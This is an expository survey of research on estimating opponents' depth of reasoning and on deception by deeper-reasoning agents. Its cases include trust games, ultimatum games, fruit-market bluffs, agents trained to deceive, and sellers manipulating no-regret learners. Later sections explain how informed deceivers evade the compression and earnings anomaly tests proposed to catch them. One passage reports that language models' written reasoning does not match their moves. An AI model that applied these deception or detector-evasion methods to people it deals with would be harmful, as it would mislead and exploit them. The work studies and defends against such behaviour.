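The standard mathematical description starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models an agent that must act without seeing everything that matters. The agent assigns a probability to each possible hidden state of the world, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the rounds it looks ahead. In an interactive POMDP, the hidden state includes the other agent's preferences and beliefs. Those beliefs may be about the first agent's beliefs, which may in turn be about the other agent's, and so on. To stop this regress, the model gives each agent a finite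 depth of mentalising, and an agent at the lowest level does not model anyone.

*Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) applies this to a ten-round game of trust. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much of it as they like. If the investor sends all 20 and the trustee returns half of the 60, both finish the round with 30. Real investors typically send about half of their units, but perfect reasoners who cared only about money would never send anything. The trustee would keep everything in the last round, so the investor would send nothing then. That would leave the trustee no reason to return anything in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

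Three numbers describe each player in the model. The first is guilt, α, which can be 0, 0.4 or 1. A player values a round at their own payoff minus α times any amount by which it exceeds their partner's. To a trustee holding 60 units, keeping everything is worth 60 with no guilt, 36 with guilt of 0.4 and nothing with guilt of 1, while an even split is worth 30 in every case. A trustee with guilt of 0.4 will therefore return half only if they expect this to bring larger investments later. Whether they expect this depends partly on the second number, the planning horizon, which Hula and colleagues allowed to be zero, two or seven further rounds.

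The third number is the depth of mentalising, and its levels differ from those in the guessing game. Here, a level-0 player already learns how fair the partner is. A level-1 player also knows that the partner is learning about them, and a level-2 player knows that the partner knows this.

Some of these levels are impossible to tell apart. A level-0 trustee believes that nothing they do will change the investor, so they gain nothing from planning and act as if they had no model of the investor. A level-1 investor expects such a trustee and therefore behaves exactly like a level-0 investor. Hula and colleagues proved that only even levels produce new behaviour in investors and only odd levels in trustees. An earlier analysis that treated all levels as distinct misclassified almost every level-1 trustee with low guilt as level 2.

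### Working backwards from ten rounds of choices

The players in this model estimate only their partner's guilt. Each type of partner starts with a weight of 1, and after each of the partner's actions the player adds the probability that this type would have taken it. If the three types would have made a repayment with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the weights become 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and the player gives the guiltiest type a probability of 40%, compared with 60% under exact Bayesian updating. The simplified rule makes players slow to change their minds, so one stingy repayment doesn't destroy trust built up over several rounds.

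To choose an action, a player has to imagine how the game might continue, including what the partner will come to believe. Hula and colleagues reduced the choices to five sizes of investment and five of repayment. This gives 21 possible outcomes a round rather than 25, because a trustee who receives nothing has nothing to return. Seven rounds have 1.8 billion possible sequences of outcomes. Earlier studies had therefore let players plan only two rounds ahead.

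Hula and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a sample of the possible futures. The program draws a partner type from the player's current beliefs, assumes it is the true one, and simulates the game up to the planning horizon. It repeats this thousands of times, favoring actions that have done well so far but still trying those it has tested less, and averages the results for each action. About 25,000 simulations were enough for fairly stable values and took less than two minutes for the first move. When planning two rounds ahead, the method was 200 times faster than the earlier calculation.

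To estimate a real player's depth, horizon and guilt, a researcher works backward from the player's choices. For each combination of the three numbers, the program calculates how likely such a player would have been to make each of the ten choices, given the game so far. It allows for noisy decisions, much as the level-k formula does. The estimate is the combination that makes the whole record of choices most likely. This method, called maximum likelihood, is equivalent to doing Bayesian inference with an equal prior for every combination and picking the most probable one.

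Hula and colleagues tested the method on simulated players whose true parameters they knew. It recovered guilt very reliably but slightly overestimated how deeply trustees reasoned. The largest error occurred when investors who planned seven rounds ahead faced trustees who planned only two. The method often inferred that these investors also planned only two rounds ahead. A short-sighted trustee takes the money too early for far-sighted cooperation to be profitable, so a far-sighted investor makes the same choices as a short-sighted one. An exploiter faces the same difficulty, because how it plays determines what it can learn about its counterpart.

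In the simulations, reasoning deeply about the other player was of little use without planning far enough ahead. When a level-2 investor planned two rounds ahead and a level-1 trustee planned seven, the trustee took advantage of the investor for almost the whole game, even though a level-2 investor should be able to recognize that a level-1 trustee is acting fair in order to cheat later.

### What the estimates say about real players

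In *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012) had already fitted an earlier version of the model to 195 pairs of people, with planning fixed at two rounds. They classified 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. The level-0 investors invested little throughout and earned significantly less than the others, while level-1 and level-2 investors earned about the same.

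It is doubtful that half of these investors were really shallow thinkers. Hula and colleagues reanalysed the data and noted that the earlier model assumed level-0 investors never learn about their partner. Without that assumption, and with its other settings unchanged, the model would have predicted investors' choices worse than guessing. Their own version, with longer planning horizons, gave the choices people made an average probability of about 31%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. It also suggested that investors planned less far ahead when their trustee had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often makes relationships unstable.

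That last finding did not hold under a better model. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, reanalysed 93 of the pairs and found that the old model overestimated investments with these trustees by about 30%. It also failed to capture cases where an investor responded to a poor repayment by sending nothing. They added two traits to the model, a reluctance to risk one's own money and a tendency to become irritated when a partner returns less than expected. The average probability the model assigned to people's actual choices rose to 43% for investors and 47% for trustees, and the difference in investors' planning was no longer significant.

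If the model leaves out a trait that affects play, it may wrongly attribute that trait's effects to depth or horizon, and a cautious or angry counterpart can look short-sighted. This error matters to an exploiter because a short-sighted investor may tolerate a small repayment, while an irritated one may stop investing and leave nothing to exploit.

Most estimates of people's planning horizons in this game are short. Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018), in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, had 330 adults play as investors against a program that copied the responses of real trustees. The model allowed horizons of one to four rounds. The average was 2.45 for people who had received intensive early education in a trial in the 1970s, 2.08 for the trial's control group and 2.01 for a comparison group from another town. Only the difference between the first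 and last groups was significant. None of the groups earned significantly more than the others, so planning an extra half-round ahead seems to have had little effect on earnings.

Researchers made all of these estimates by analysing finished games. The players in the models never try to work out each other's depth or horizon. Hula and colleagues considered it radically harder to let them do so, and recommended looking for a simpler game. Mu and colleagues' coordination game, in which an AI agent estimated its partner's depth while playing, is simple enough, but it has only two actions and no long-term planning.

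### Search depth in board games

In chess and similar games, the planning horizon is the number of moves a player looks ahead. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, model an opponent as a search depth and a function that scores positions. If an agent knows the scoring function, it can calculate which move a player would choose at each search depth and compare these predictions with the opponent's past moves.

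The agent usually doesn't know the opponent's scoring function, so a surprising move might come from a deeper search or from a different way of scoring positions. Carmel and Markovitch also developed an algorithm that learns the opponent's search depth and scoring function together. When their program's feature list included everything the opponent used to score positions, the program needed only a few examples to build a model that agreed almost perfectly with the opponent's moves. The opponent's strategy was fixed, which made it much easier to model than a person who tires or improves.

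Researchers have since made similar estimates for people. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* draws on an earlier study of a version of four-in-a-row. That study's model of experienced players, who had played for hours, corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. Newcomers may search much less.

A language model's written reasoning can be a misleading guide to how far ahead it plans. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) took the sequences of moves that models considered in writing during a board game and used them to predict the move each model then made. One predictor used the whole tree of possibilities, assuming that each side picks its best continuation. The other scored only the positions one move ahead. The second predictor fitted the models' choices better, so the models wrote about distant positions without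 acting on them. In Zhang and Sarkar's games, by contrast, the depth in a model's written reasoning nearly always matched its action when the model had a description of the opponent. An exploiter that can read its counterpart's reasoning would still benefit from checking it against the counterpart's moves.

### Estimating the level during a chase

Guan, Maity and colleagues (2020), in *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games*, let each side estimate the other's level during the game. One vehicle chases another across an 18-by-18 grid with obstacles and unpredictable wind, and the evader wins if it reaches one of two exits. Level-0 vehicles move at random but avoid immediate crashes.

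Their simpler algorithm assumes that both vehicles keep the same level throughout. After each move, it picks the opponent level that would make the observed path most probable. It can use the whole path or only the most recent moves. In the second algorithm, the agent estimates the opponent's level from recent moves at every step and then plays one level higher, up to a maximum set by its computing resources. The agent still assumes that the opponent's level is constant. In an example where both vehicles adapted in this way, their levels swung widely at first and then settled.

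The gains from choosing the right level were modest. Against a level-2 pursuer, the evader won 47.5% of 1,500 simulated games at level 1, 53.8% at level 3 and about 53% at levels 4 to 6. Against a level-2 evader, the pursuer also did best at level 3, winning 51.7%, but levels 4 to 6 were within a percentage point of that, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Unlike in the 11–20 game, reasoning too deeply barely lowered the win rate.

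This is because vehicles at high levels do nearly the same thing in most positions, which also makes them hard to tell apart. In Guan and colleagues' examples, a level-3 evader identified a level-2 pursuer with some confidence, but the level-2 pursuer had trouble telling whether the evader was at level 3 or level 4. At least in games where play changes less and less as the levels rise, an agent can therefore expect its estimates to be least certain where mistakes matter least.

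### Playing below one's true depth

A counterpart that knows its level is being estimated can try to distort the estimate. Guan and colleagues did not study this, but their framework would allow it, because a vehicle with a maximum level of 3 can also play at levels 0, 1 and 2, and both algorithms assume that the opponent's level does not change.

The 11–20 game shows how much this could be worth. Suppose the exploiter from the worked example, with the same prior and λ = 3, meets a counterpart who could reason three steps but asks for 19 in the first three rounds. The exploiter asks for 18 and earns 38 shekels in each of those rounds, while the counterpart gets 19, one less than it could have guaranteed itself. After three rounds, the exploiter is more than 99% sure that it faces a level-1 player. The counterpart then switches to 17 and earns 37 a round, while the exploiter keeps asking for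 18 and gets only that. The exploiter's best reply changes only after four such requests. Over the seven rounds, the counterpart earns 205 shekels and the exploiter 186. If the counterpart had asked for 17 from the start, the exploiter would have adjusted after one round.

The exploiter can protect itself by giving less weight to old evidence. If it used only the last three rounds, as Guan and colleagues' moving window allows, it would adjust after the counterpart requested 17 twice rather than four times. But three rounds provide little evidence about an honest counterpart who makes mistakes. The exploiter could also allow for the possibility that the counterpart changes level, but every estimate would then take longer to settle.

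A counterpart can also play at a shallower level than it is capable of without meaning to mislead, as the students in Alaoui and Penta's experiment seem to have done against opponents they considered less sophisticated. If the counterpart's opinion of the exploiter changes, it may play at a deeper level. An exploiter that took the early rounds as a measure of ability would then have underestimated the counterpart, just as it would if the counterpart had hidden its ability on purpose.

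## Misleading a counterpart who reasons less deeply, and how it can notice

A player in the 11–20 game who asks for 19 to look shallow, and later switches to 17, profits from a false belief it has created in its opponent. An agent that reasons more deeply than its counterpart can do this systematically, because it can work out in advance what the counterpart will conclude from each move. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulated such agents and then gave the shallower side a way to notice that something was wrong. It builds on the interactive POMDP, a model of beliefs about beliefs.

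### Why a shallow model misreads a deep player

The simulated agents differ in their depth of mentalising. An agent at the lowest depth, −1, only reacts to what happens. Every other agent assumes that its counterpart is exactly one step shallower. A depth 0 agent tries to infer which kind of depth −1 agent it is facing, and a depth 1 agent can simulate what a depth 0 counterpart will infer.

Suppose an agent at depth 0 meets one at depth 1. The deeper agent has a complete model of the shallower one, including how it updates its beliefs. The shallower agent would need a model that contained a model of itself to represent the deeper one, and its finite depth rules this out. No agent in the hierarchy can therefore represent an agent deeper than itself. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayesian inference only moves probability among the types the agent considered at the start, so the agent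 will settle on a wrong type if the true one was not among them.

This limit applies to one family of models. A person can suspect a salesman of lying without being able to simulate his plan. Some other models of deception include that kind of suspicion from the start. The limit also does little harm when both sides want the same thing, because the agent that reasons more deeply then has no reason to hide anything.

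When two agents' interests conflict, the one that reasons more deeply can plan how its moves will change the other's beliefs. It values each possible move by its immediate payoff plus the later payoffs it leads to. Those later payoffs depend on the counterpart's replies, which depend on what the counterpart believes after seeing the move. A move that loses money now can therefore be the best one if it leads the counterpart to make a mistake that the deeper agent profits from later.

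### A generous opening in the ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered; otherwise, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver is at depth 0 and can imagine three kinds of sender. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability. A flexible sender gains from any deal that leaves it more than 0.1 of the unit, while a tough sender needs to keep more than 0.5. Both open close to zero and raise their offer after a refusal, until a higher offer would no longer be worth making.

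The receiver gains by refusing a low offer from a flexible or tough sender, because the next offer will be better. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the receiver's answer, so the receiver does best to accept any offer it makes. When the sender really is one of these three types, the receiver quickly works out which.

A depth-1 sender can simulate all of this, and it exploits the receiver by pretending to be a random sender. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a flexible or tough sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and stops bargaining. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, the receiver considered "random" the most likely explanation in all 12 rounds.

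According to Alon and colleagues, this belief persists because the receiver only compares its three explanations with one another and never checks whether the best one explains the offers well. A random sender is as likely to make eleven offers of 0.1 in a row as any other particular sequence of eleven offers, so low offers can never rule out the random type.

Alon and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the reward the receiver expected, given its beliefs, with the reward it got. A deceptive sender with the flexible sender's preferences kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with the tough sender's preferences kept 70% more. A truly random sender would keep half of the money on average, so these figures would correspond to keeping about 0.70 and 0.85 of each unit.

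This disguise works only if the receiver's list of possible sender types includes random senders. If it doesn't, another disguise would work as long as the receiver treats at least one type on its list in a way that suits the deceiver better than how it would treat the deceiver's true type.

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it earns the deceiver at least as much as honesty would, makes the victim favour a false explanation, leads the victim to a worse choice because of that false belief, and is undetectable to the victim. This definition is broad enough to also cover the receiver's own tactic of refusing offers so that a flexible sender raises them. Deception differs from ordinary exploitation of a habit, such as always playing paper against someone who likes rock, because the deceiver creates the error it exploits.

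### A buyer who feigns interest

The same planning produces a familiar bargaining trick in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, which lowers the buyer's payoff by the distance walked. A seller who knows the distances watches this choice and then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer takes one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

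A naive buyer thinks only about the current choice. If it walks nine steps to an orange when an apple is one step away, it must value the orange at 9 or more, so a seller at depth 0 can charge almost 9 for the next one. A buyer at depth 1 foresees this. Suppose it values oranges at 9.5 and apples at 0.5. If it eats the nearby apple instead, the seller infers only that the buyer values apples at more than 1, and prices both fruits at about 5. The table works through this case without the small random errors that the model allows.

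| | Walks to the orange | Feigns interest in the apple |
|---|---|---|
| First fruit, minus the walk | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Price of the second orange | about 9 | about 5 |
| Second orange, minus its price | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

The buyer gives up 1 on the first fruit and saves about 4 on the second. When the apple is further away, the buyer loses more by feigning interest in it and distorts its choices less. For example, it takes an apple seven steps away only if the apple is worth about 7.5 to it, whereas a naive buyer would take it at 7. The seller then underestimates how much this buyer likes apples and charges too little.

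A seller at depth 2 expects the bluff and ignores the choice of a nearby fruit. In the example above, this hardly raises the price of the orange. The seller is no longer fooled, but it still doesn't know what the buyer likes, so it has no reason to move either price far from 5. Its scepticism matters more if a buyer walks to the distant fruit. Only a buyer with a very strong preference would now do that, so the seller charges more for that fruit.

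These buyers deceive without being told to or rewarded for it, because planning against a seller whose interests differ from theirs leads them to do so. But many AI agents learn by trial and error instead of simulating an opponent's beliefs. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) added a bonus to such agents' reward to train them to mislead. In their game, one red soldier tries to find and kill a general whom four blue soldiers are trying to rescue, and nobody can see which side anyone else is on.

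The bonus is −log(ρ), where ρ is the factor by which a Bayesian observer would multiply its probability for the soldier's true role after seeing the action. Suppose a soldier is red and the observer thinks there is a 20% chance of that. An action that red soldiers take half the time and others take a tenth of the time would raise the probability to 56%, for a bonus of about −1.0. If those frequencies were reversed, the probability would fall to 5%, for a bonus of about 1.4. A soldier gains nothing by pretending when nobody is watching. Aitchison and colleagues found that red soldiers trained with the bonus deceived the others and also performed better. They kept the bonus to roughly a quarter of the total reward so that the agents would still try to win.

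### Two tests for an opponent outside the model

A receiver at depth 0 cannot work out what a deeper sender is doing, but it can notice that none of its explanations fits. In the defence proposed in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the receiver runs two tests after every offer for each type of sender it can imagine.

The first test checks whether the offers are typical of the type. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from such a sender and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive data more than varied data. It then compresses the offers it received and compares their compression ratio with the 200 simulated ones. A threshold, δ, sets how close to the middle the ratio has to be. At δ = 0.1, the real sequence passes if its ratio lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and at δ = 0.3 it has to lie between the 30th and 70th. A long run of identical low offers fails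 because it compresses much better than a typical random sequence.

The second test applies the same check to the receiver's earnings. The receiver simulates how much it would have earned so far against each type, and checks whether its actual total falls between the percentiles set by a second threshold, ω. A higher ω again makes the test stricter. The test also fails a sender when the receiver earns surprisingly much, although the receiver could easily disable that part.

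If a type fails either test even once, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no type is left, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and refuses every further offer, a policy game theorists call a grim trigger. This hurts the receiver as well, much as the irritated investors in Hula and colleagues' trust game hurt themselves by sending nothing. But a deeper sender can simulate the receiver, including its tests, so it knows in advance that greed will end the trade. The threat therefore works because of the same foresight that makes the deception possible. A greedy sender without that foresight would trigger the refusals, and both would lose.

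If the receiver accepts everything, a truly random sender pays it 6 units over 12 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The earnings test then has these approximate limits at the end of the game:

| ω | Totals that pass | Least a deceiver can pay per round | Truly random senders who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 to 7.4 | 0.38 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 5.1 to 6.9 | 0.42 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 0.45 | 60% |

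A deceiver who wants to pass for random until the end has to give the receiver about four times the 0.1 a round that Alon and colleagues treat as the payoff of a fully deceived receiver. The flexible sender could accept this, but a tough sender, who needs to keep half of each unit, would gain almost nothing. As the last column shows, the defence's limits also catch many senders who really are random.

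### How an informed deceiver adapts

In the simulations, the deceptive senders knew exactly how the tests worked. They still pretended to be random, but did it better by mixing higher offers with low ones to keep the receiver's total within the limits, and by varying the amounts so that the sequence would not compress too well. Eventually, the next offer that would pass was no longer worth making, so they made a lower one, and the receiver ended the trade.

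With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Raising δ to 0.3 ended trade with the flexible sender after six rounds, but earnings were still more equal than without the defence. The earnings test usually triggered the refusals first, though the compression test did so more often when the earnings limits were loose.

A more equal result can leave the receiver worse off. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two thresholds. Against a flexible deceiver, the best combination doubled the receiver's average earnings from 0.1 to 0.2 a round, but some cut them by more than half. A tough deceiver triggered the refusals so early that the receiver usually earned less than 0.1, although the deceiver lost a great deal too. The receiver earned more than 0.1 against the tough deceiver only when both thresholds were set to 0.1, their lowest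 value.

When the sender really was random, the defence could only hurt the receiver, whose earnings fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round even with loose thresholds. The probability of a false alarm during a game was below one half when both thresholds were 0.1, and close to one at the strictest settings. This probability can only grow as the game goes on, because the receiver repeats the tests every round and never reinstates a type it has rejected.

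Against a random sender, the defence lowers the receiver's income by about 0.1 a round, which is as large as its best gain against a flexible deceiver. On these figures, it would raise the receiver's income overall only if the receiver met flexible deceivers at least as often as random senders, and tough deceivers would weaken the case further. The defence is more useful to a receiver that wants to discourage deception or would rather lose money than be cheated.

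### Calling a bluff in a zero-sum game

The defence works more cleanly in a second game. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the details. In each of 12 rounds, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random at the start, and only the row player may know which. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end. The numbers below show what the row player wins and the column player loses.

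| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A naive row player prefers the top row in game 1 and the bottom row in game 2. A column player at depth 0 can therefore infer the game from the row player's choice and pick the column where it loses nothing. A row player at depth 1 exploits this inference. In game 1, it opens with the bottom row, so the column player concludes that they are in game 2 and chooses left, and the row player wins 4.

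A column player at depth 2 recognises the bottom row as a bluff and chooses right, which makes the row player lose 2. The row player cannot model an opponent that recognises the bluff, so it treats these choices as random errors and keeps losing.

The defence protects the row player. Because the payoffs are hidden, the row player can only test whether the opponent's behaviour is typical. The test compares how often the opponent chooses each column with how often a modelled opponent would. Repeatedly choosing right is highly unusual for a column player at depth 0. When the row player notices this, it switches to the row whose worst result is least bad. In game 1 that is the top row, the honest choice. The deeper column player then does best to choose the middle, and both get 0. This cautious policy, called minimax, suits a zero-sum game because the player can punish the other without sacrificing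 anything, whereas in the ultimatum game the players have a joint gain to lose.

### When a mismatch means something else

A counterpart that behaves strangely may be deceptive, but it may also have made a mistake, have preferences that the agent's model leaves out, be more generous than expected, or reason less deeply than the agent assumed. The tests in *ℵ-IPOMDP* cannot distinguish these cases, and an unforgiving response treats them all as attacks. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, and note that players who could communicate might need only a warning. They also compare an oversensitive version of the mechanism to paranoia.

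Erratic behaviour makes detection harder, because almost any action is typical of an erratic partner. Neither test would detect a perfect imitation, but in these games the deceiver would gain little from one, since it would have to pay the receiver what the imitated sender pays.

The earnings test also needs a reliable estimate of what an honest partner would pay. The simulated receiver has one because its designers gave it accurate models of three honest senders. In Project Deal, the people who seemed not to notice that a weaker AI model was getting them worse prices probably had no such estimate. Alon and colleagues propose running similar checks on the output of language models, but their evidence comes from simulated agents in two small games.

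Some evidence from human negotiation suggests that valuing a deal helps to expose a lie. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Their program extracts the proposed agreement from a message, estimates its value to each side, and combines this with features of the text. When the program flagged a message as deceptive, it was usually right, while a comparison language model flagged many truthful messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest using such a detector to make people pause and question a suspicious proposal. A false alarm would then waste a little time, whereas in the ultimatum game it ends the trade.

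### What extra depth is worth

In the 11–20 game, the most profitable depth was one step above the counterpart's, and going further cost money. Planning over beliefs also brings diminishing returns, at least in the few settings simulated so far. In the fruit market, deception was valuable to a buyer at depth 1, but the seller's scepticism then left a buyer at depth 3 little room to gain more. The deeper buyer has to keep up the same bluff, because the sceptical seller would otherwise overcharge it, and it can add only minor tricks when the two fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefits of depth probably level off in settings like theirs.

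The computation required grows quickly as an agent reasons more deeply. By one estimate, an agent at depth k that considers M possible models of its counterpart has to solve M^k planning problems. With three models, that is 3 problems at depth 1 and 81 at depth 4.

Aitchison and colleagues similarly limited their agents to two layers of beliefs about beliefs, citing earlier work in which agents with one or two layers beat shallower opponents but further layers added little. The value of a layer may also depend on the situation. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij, who study such agents in negotiation, state their conclusion in the title of a 2022 paper, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*. "Higher-order" means reasoning about what others believe about beliefs.

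Reasoning too deeply can also hurt an agent. The agents in these models assume that their counterpart is exactly one step below them, so a deep agent that meets a naive one will suspect tricks that do not exist. In game 1 of the row-and-column game, for example, an honest row player chooses the top row. A column player at depth 2 would take this for a bluff, conclude that they are in game 2, choose right, and lose 2 a round. A column player at depth 0 would believe what it saw and lose nothing. Alon and colleagues report that in a repeated game, this kind of overly deep reasoning made agents stop trusting each other and lose money.

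### Whether deceivers win out in evolution

If deeper reasoning gives even a small advantage, deceivers might be expected to take over a population. Heller and Mohlin (2019) analyse this in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, using a model in which successful types become more common. Each individual has a level of cognitive sophistication, which takes more resources the higher it is, and a set of preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that decide its success. Individuals meet in random pairs to play a game.

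In Heller and Mohlin's model, when two individuals of different levels of sophistication meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. They assume the most powerful form of deception, in which the deceiver sees the other's preferences perfectly and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If the deception fails or both have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium for those preferences.

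The main result is that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if every pair plays efficiently, meaning that they maximise the sum of their payoffs. Suppose members of some type play inefficiently among themselves. A mutant that plays efficiently with its own kind, but otherwise behaves just like them, would do better and spread. Deceivers who waste value may therefore do well for a while, but a population that contains them will keep changing.

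Efficient play can also be unstable. Suppose cooperation gives two players 3 each, and someone who secretly defects on a cooperator gets 4, a gain of 1. If a mutant's extra sophistication reduces its payoff by c and lets it deceive naive cooperators with probability p, it gains p on average from deception, so it benefits overall if c/p is less than 1. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest such ratio, over all levels of sophistication, the effective cost of deception. They prove that in games where players can punish one another, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than this cost. For example, if c is 0.5 and the mutant fools naive players 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.25 and cooperation is stable. Raising the success rate to 60% reduces the ratio to 0.83, which makes cooperation unstable. A low enough c would have the same effect.

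This result is more reassuring about efficiency than about fairness, since an efficient outcome maximises the total payoff however it is divided. It also depends on the assumption that equally sophisticated individuals can read each other's preferences, although Heller and Mohlin examine what happens when this is relaxed.

Zero-sum games are an exception, because every outcome has the same total payoff, so efficiency rules nothing out. For rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population in which different levels coexist. Players at the same level play the equilibrium against each other, and more sophisticated players beat less sophisticated ones, but their sophistication lowers their payoff by enough to cancel out the advantage. Suppose each extra level lowers a player's payoff by 0.6 and the deeper player always wins 1 from the shallower. A population with 40% at the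 lowest level, 20% one level higher and 40% two levels higher is in balance, and a mutant at a still higher level would do worse than the rest. Every individual averages −0.6, whereas they would all have averaged 0 if everyone had stayed at the lowest level.

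## Exploiting the way a counterpart learns

An agent can manipulate a counterpart that has no beliefs about it. Many bidding and pricing programs keep a record of which actions have worked well and choose those more often. An agent that knows the program's learning rule can work out how its own moves will change the record, and so what the program will do next. Researchers call the agent that plans this way the optimizer and its counterpart the learner.

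### Three standards for a learning rule

A learner's regret is the gap between what its best single action would have earned over the whole game and what it actually earned, holding the other player's moves fixed. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round shrinks towards zero in a long game, whatever the other player does. A standard example, which Hartline (2026) reviews in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, is exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights. It keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and chooses each action with a probability proportional to

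(1 + ε)^(total so far / h)

Here h is the largest possible payoff in a round, and the learning rate ε sets how quickly the algorithm reacts. With k actions, n rounds and a suitable ε, the expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is about 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. The algorithm has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict its exact move could make that move worthless in every round.

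Exponential weights is also mean-based, which means if one action's total payoff is more than γT below another's in a game of T rounds, the learner plays the worse action with probability at most γ, and γ approaches zero as the game gets longer.

A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. For each action, it could have gained only so much by playing some other action in all the rounds where it chose that one, and this possible gain per round shrinks towards zero. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one that meets this standard.

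### What an optimizer can always secure

The usual benchmark for manipulation is the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimizer would earn per round if it committed to its best fixed strategy and the learner best-responded. That strategy may be a random mix. In rock-paper-scissors, the Stackelberg value is 0. In the stag hunt, where half a stag is worth 2 and a hare is worth 1, the Stackelberg value is 2, because when one hunter commits to the stag, the other earns more by joining in. The value is never lower than the optimizer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and it is often higher.

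Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an optimizer can secure almost this much against any no-regret learner by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The learner gradually settles on a best response to this fixed strategy. If the learner is indifferent between two replies, the optimizer shifts its mix slightly to make the reply it wants strictly better for the learner. The proof excludes games in which the learner has a redundant action, one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats. The optimizer needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm.

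This kind of commitment can help both sides. In the stag hunt, it raises a hare-catching learner's payoff from 1 to 2. The optimizer may instead earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing its play over time. This is more worrying, because it can happen only if the learner repeatedly fails to best-respond.

### The seller who starts by giving the goods away

When a seller faces a learning buyer, the Stackelberg value is the revenue from the best fixed price. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, by Mark Braverman and colleagues, gives an example where the seller earns more than that. In each round, the buyer values the item at 1/4 with probability one half, and at 1/2 or 1 with probability one quarter each. The buyer knows the current value before bidding and keeps a separate record for each value.

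Suppose there are 600 rounds, so the items are worth 300 to the buyer in total. The most the seller can earn from a fixed price is 150, with a price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The manipulative seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0, which wins nothing, or 1, which wins the item. A buyer who bids 1 pays nothing in the first 300 rounds and the full 1 in each of the last 300.

| Buyer's value | Rounds with this value | Gain while the item is free | Keeps buying until | Total paid | Final gain |
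|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 300 | 37.5 | round 400 | 50 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 150 | 37.5 | round 600 | 75 | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | 75 | round 600 | 75 | 75 |

When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer loses 3/4 on every purchase after round 300. It keeps buying until round 400 because its gains from the free period keep the total for the high bid above zero. When the item is worth 1/2, those gains last until the end. The seller collects 200, a third more than the best fixed price would bring.

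How much the scheme hurts the buyer depends on which fixed price it is compared with. At a price of 1/2, the buyer's final gains would be the same as in the table, and the seller's extra 50 comes from selling items worth 1/4 that would otherwise have gone unsold. At 1/4, the buyer would have gained 150 in total, twice as much as under the scheme. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether an exploitable learning rule could sometimes make both sides better off.

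With more bidding options, the seller can time the cheap and overpriced periods so that the buyer buys in every round and finishes with almost no gain, whatever the item is worth to it. Revenue then approaches the full 300. The seller can set the whole schedule in advance without knowing how likely each value is.

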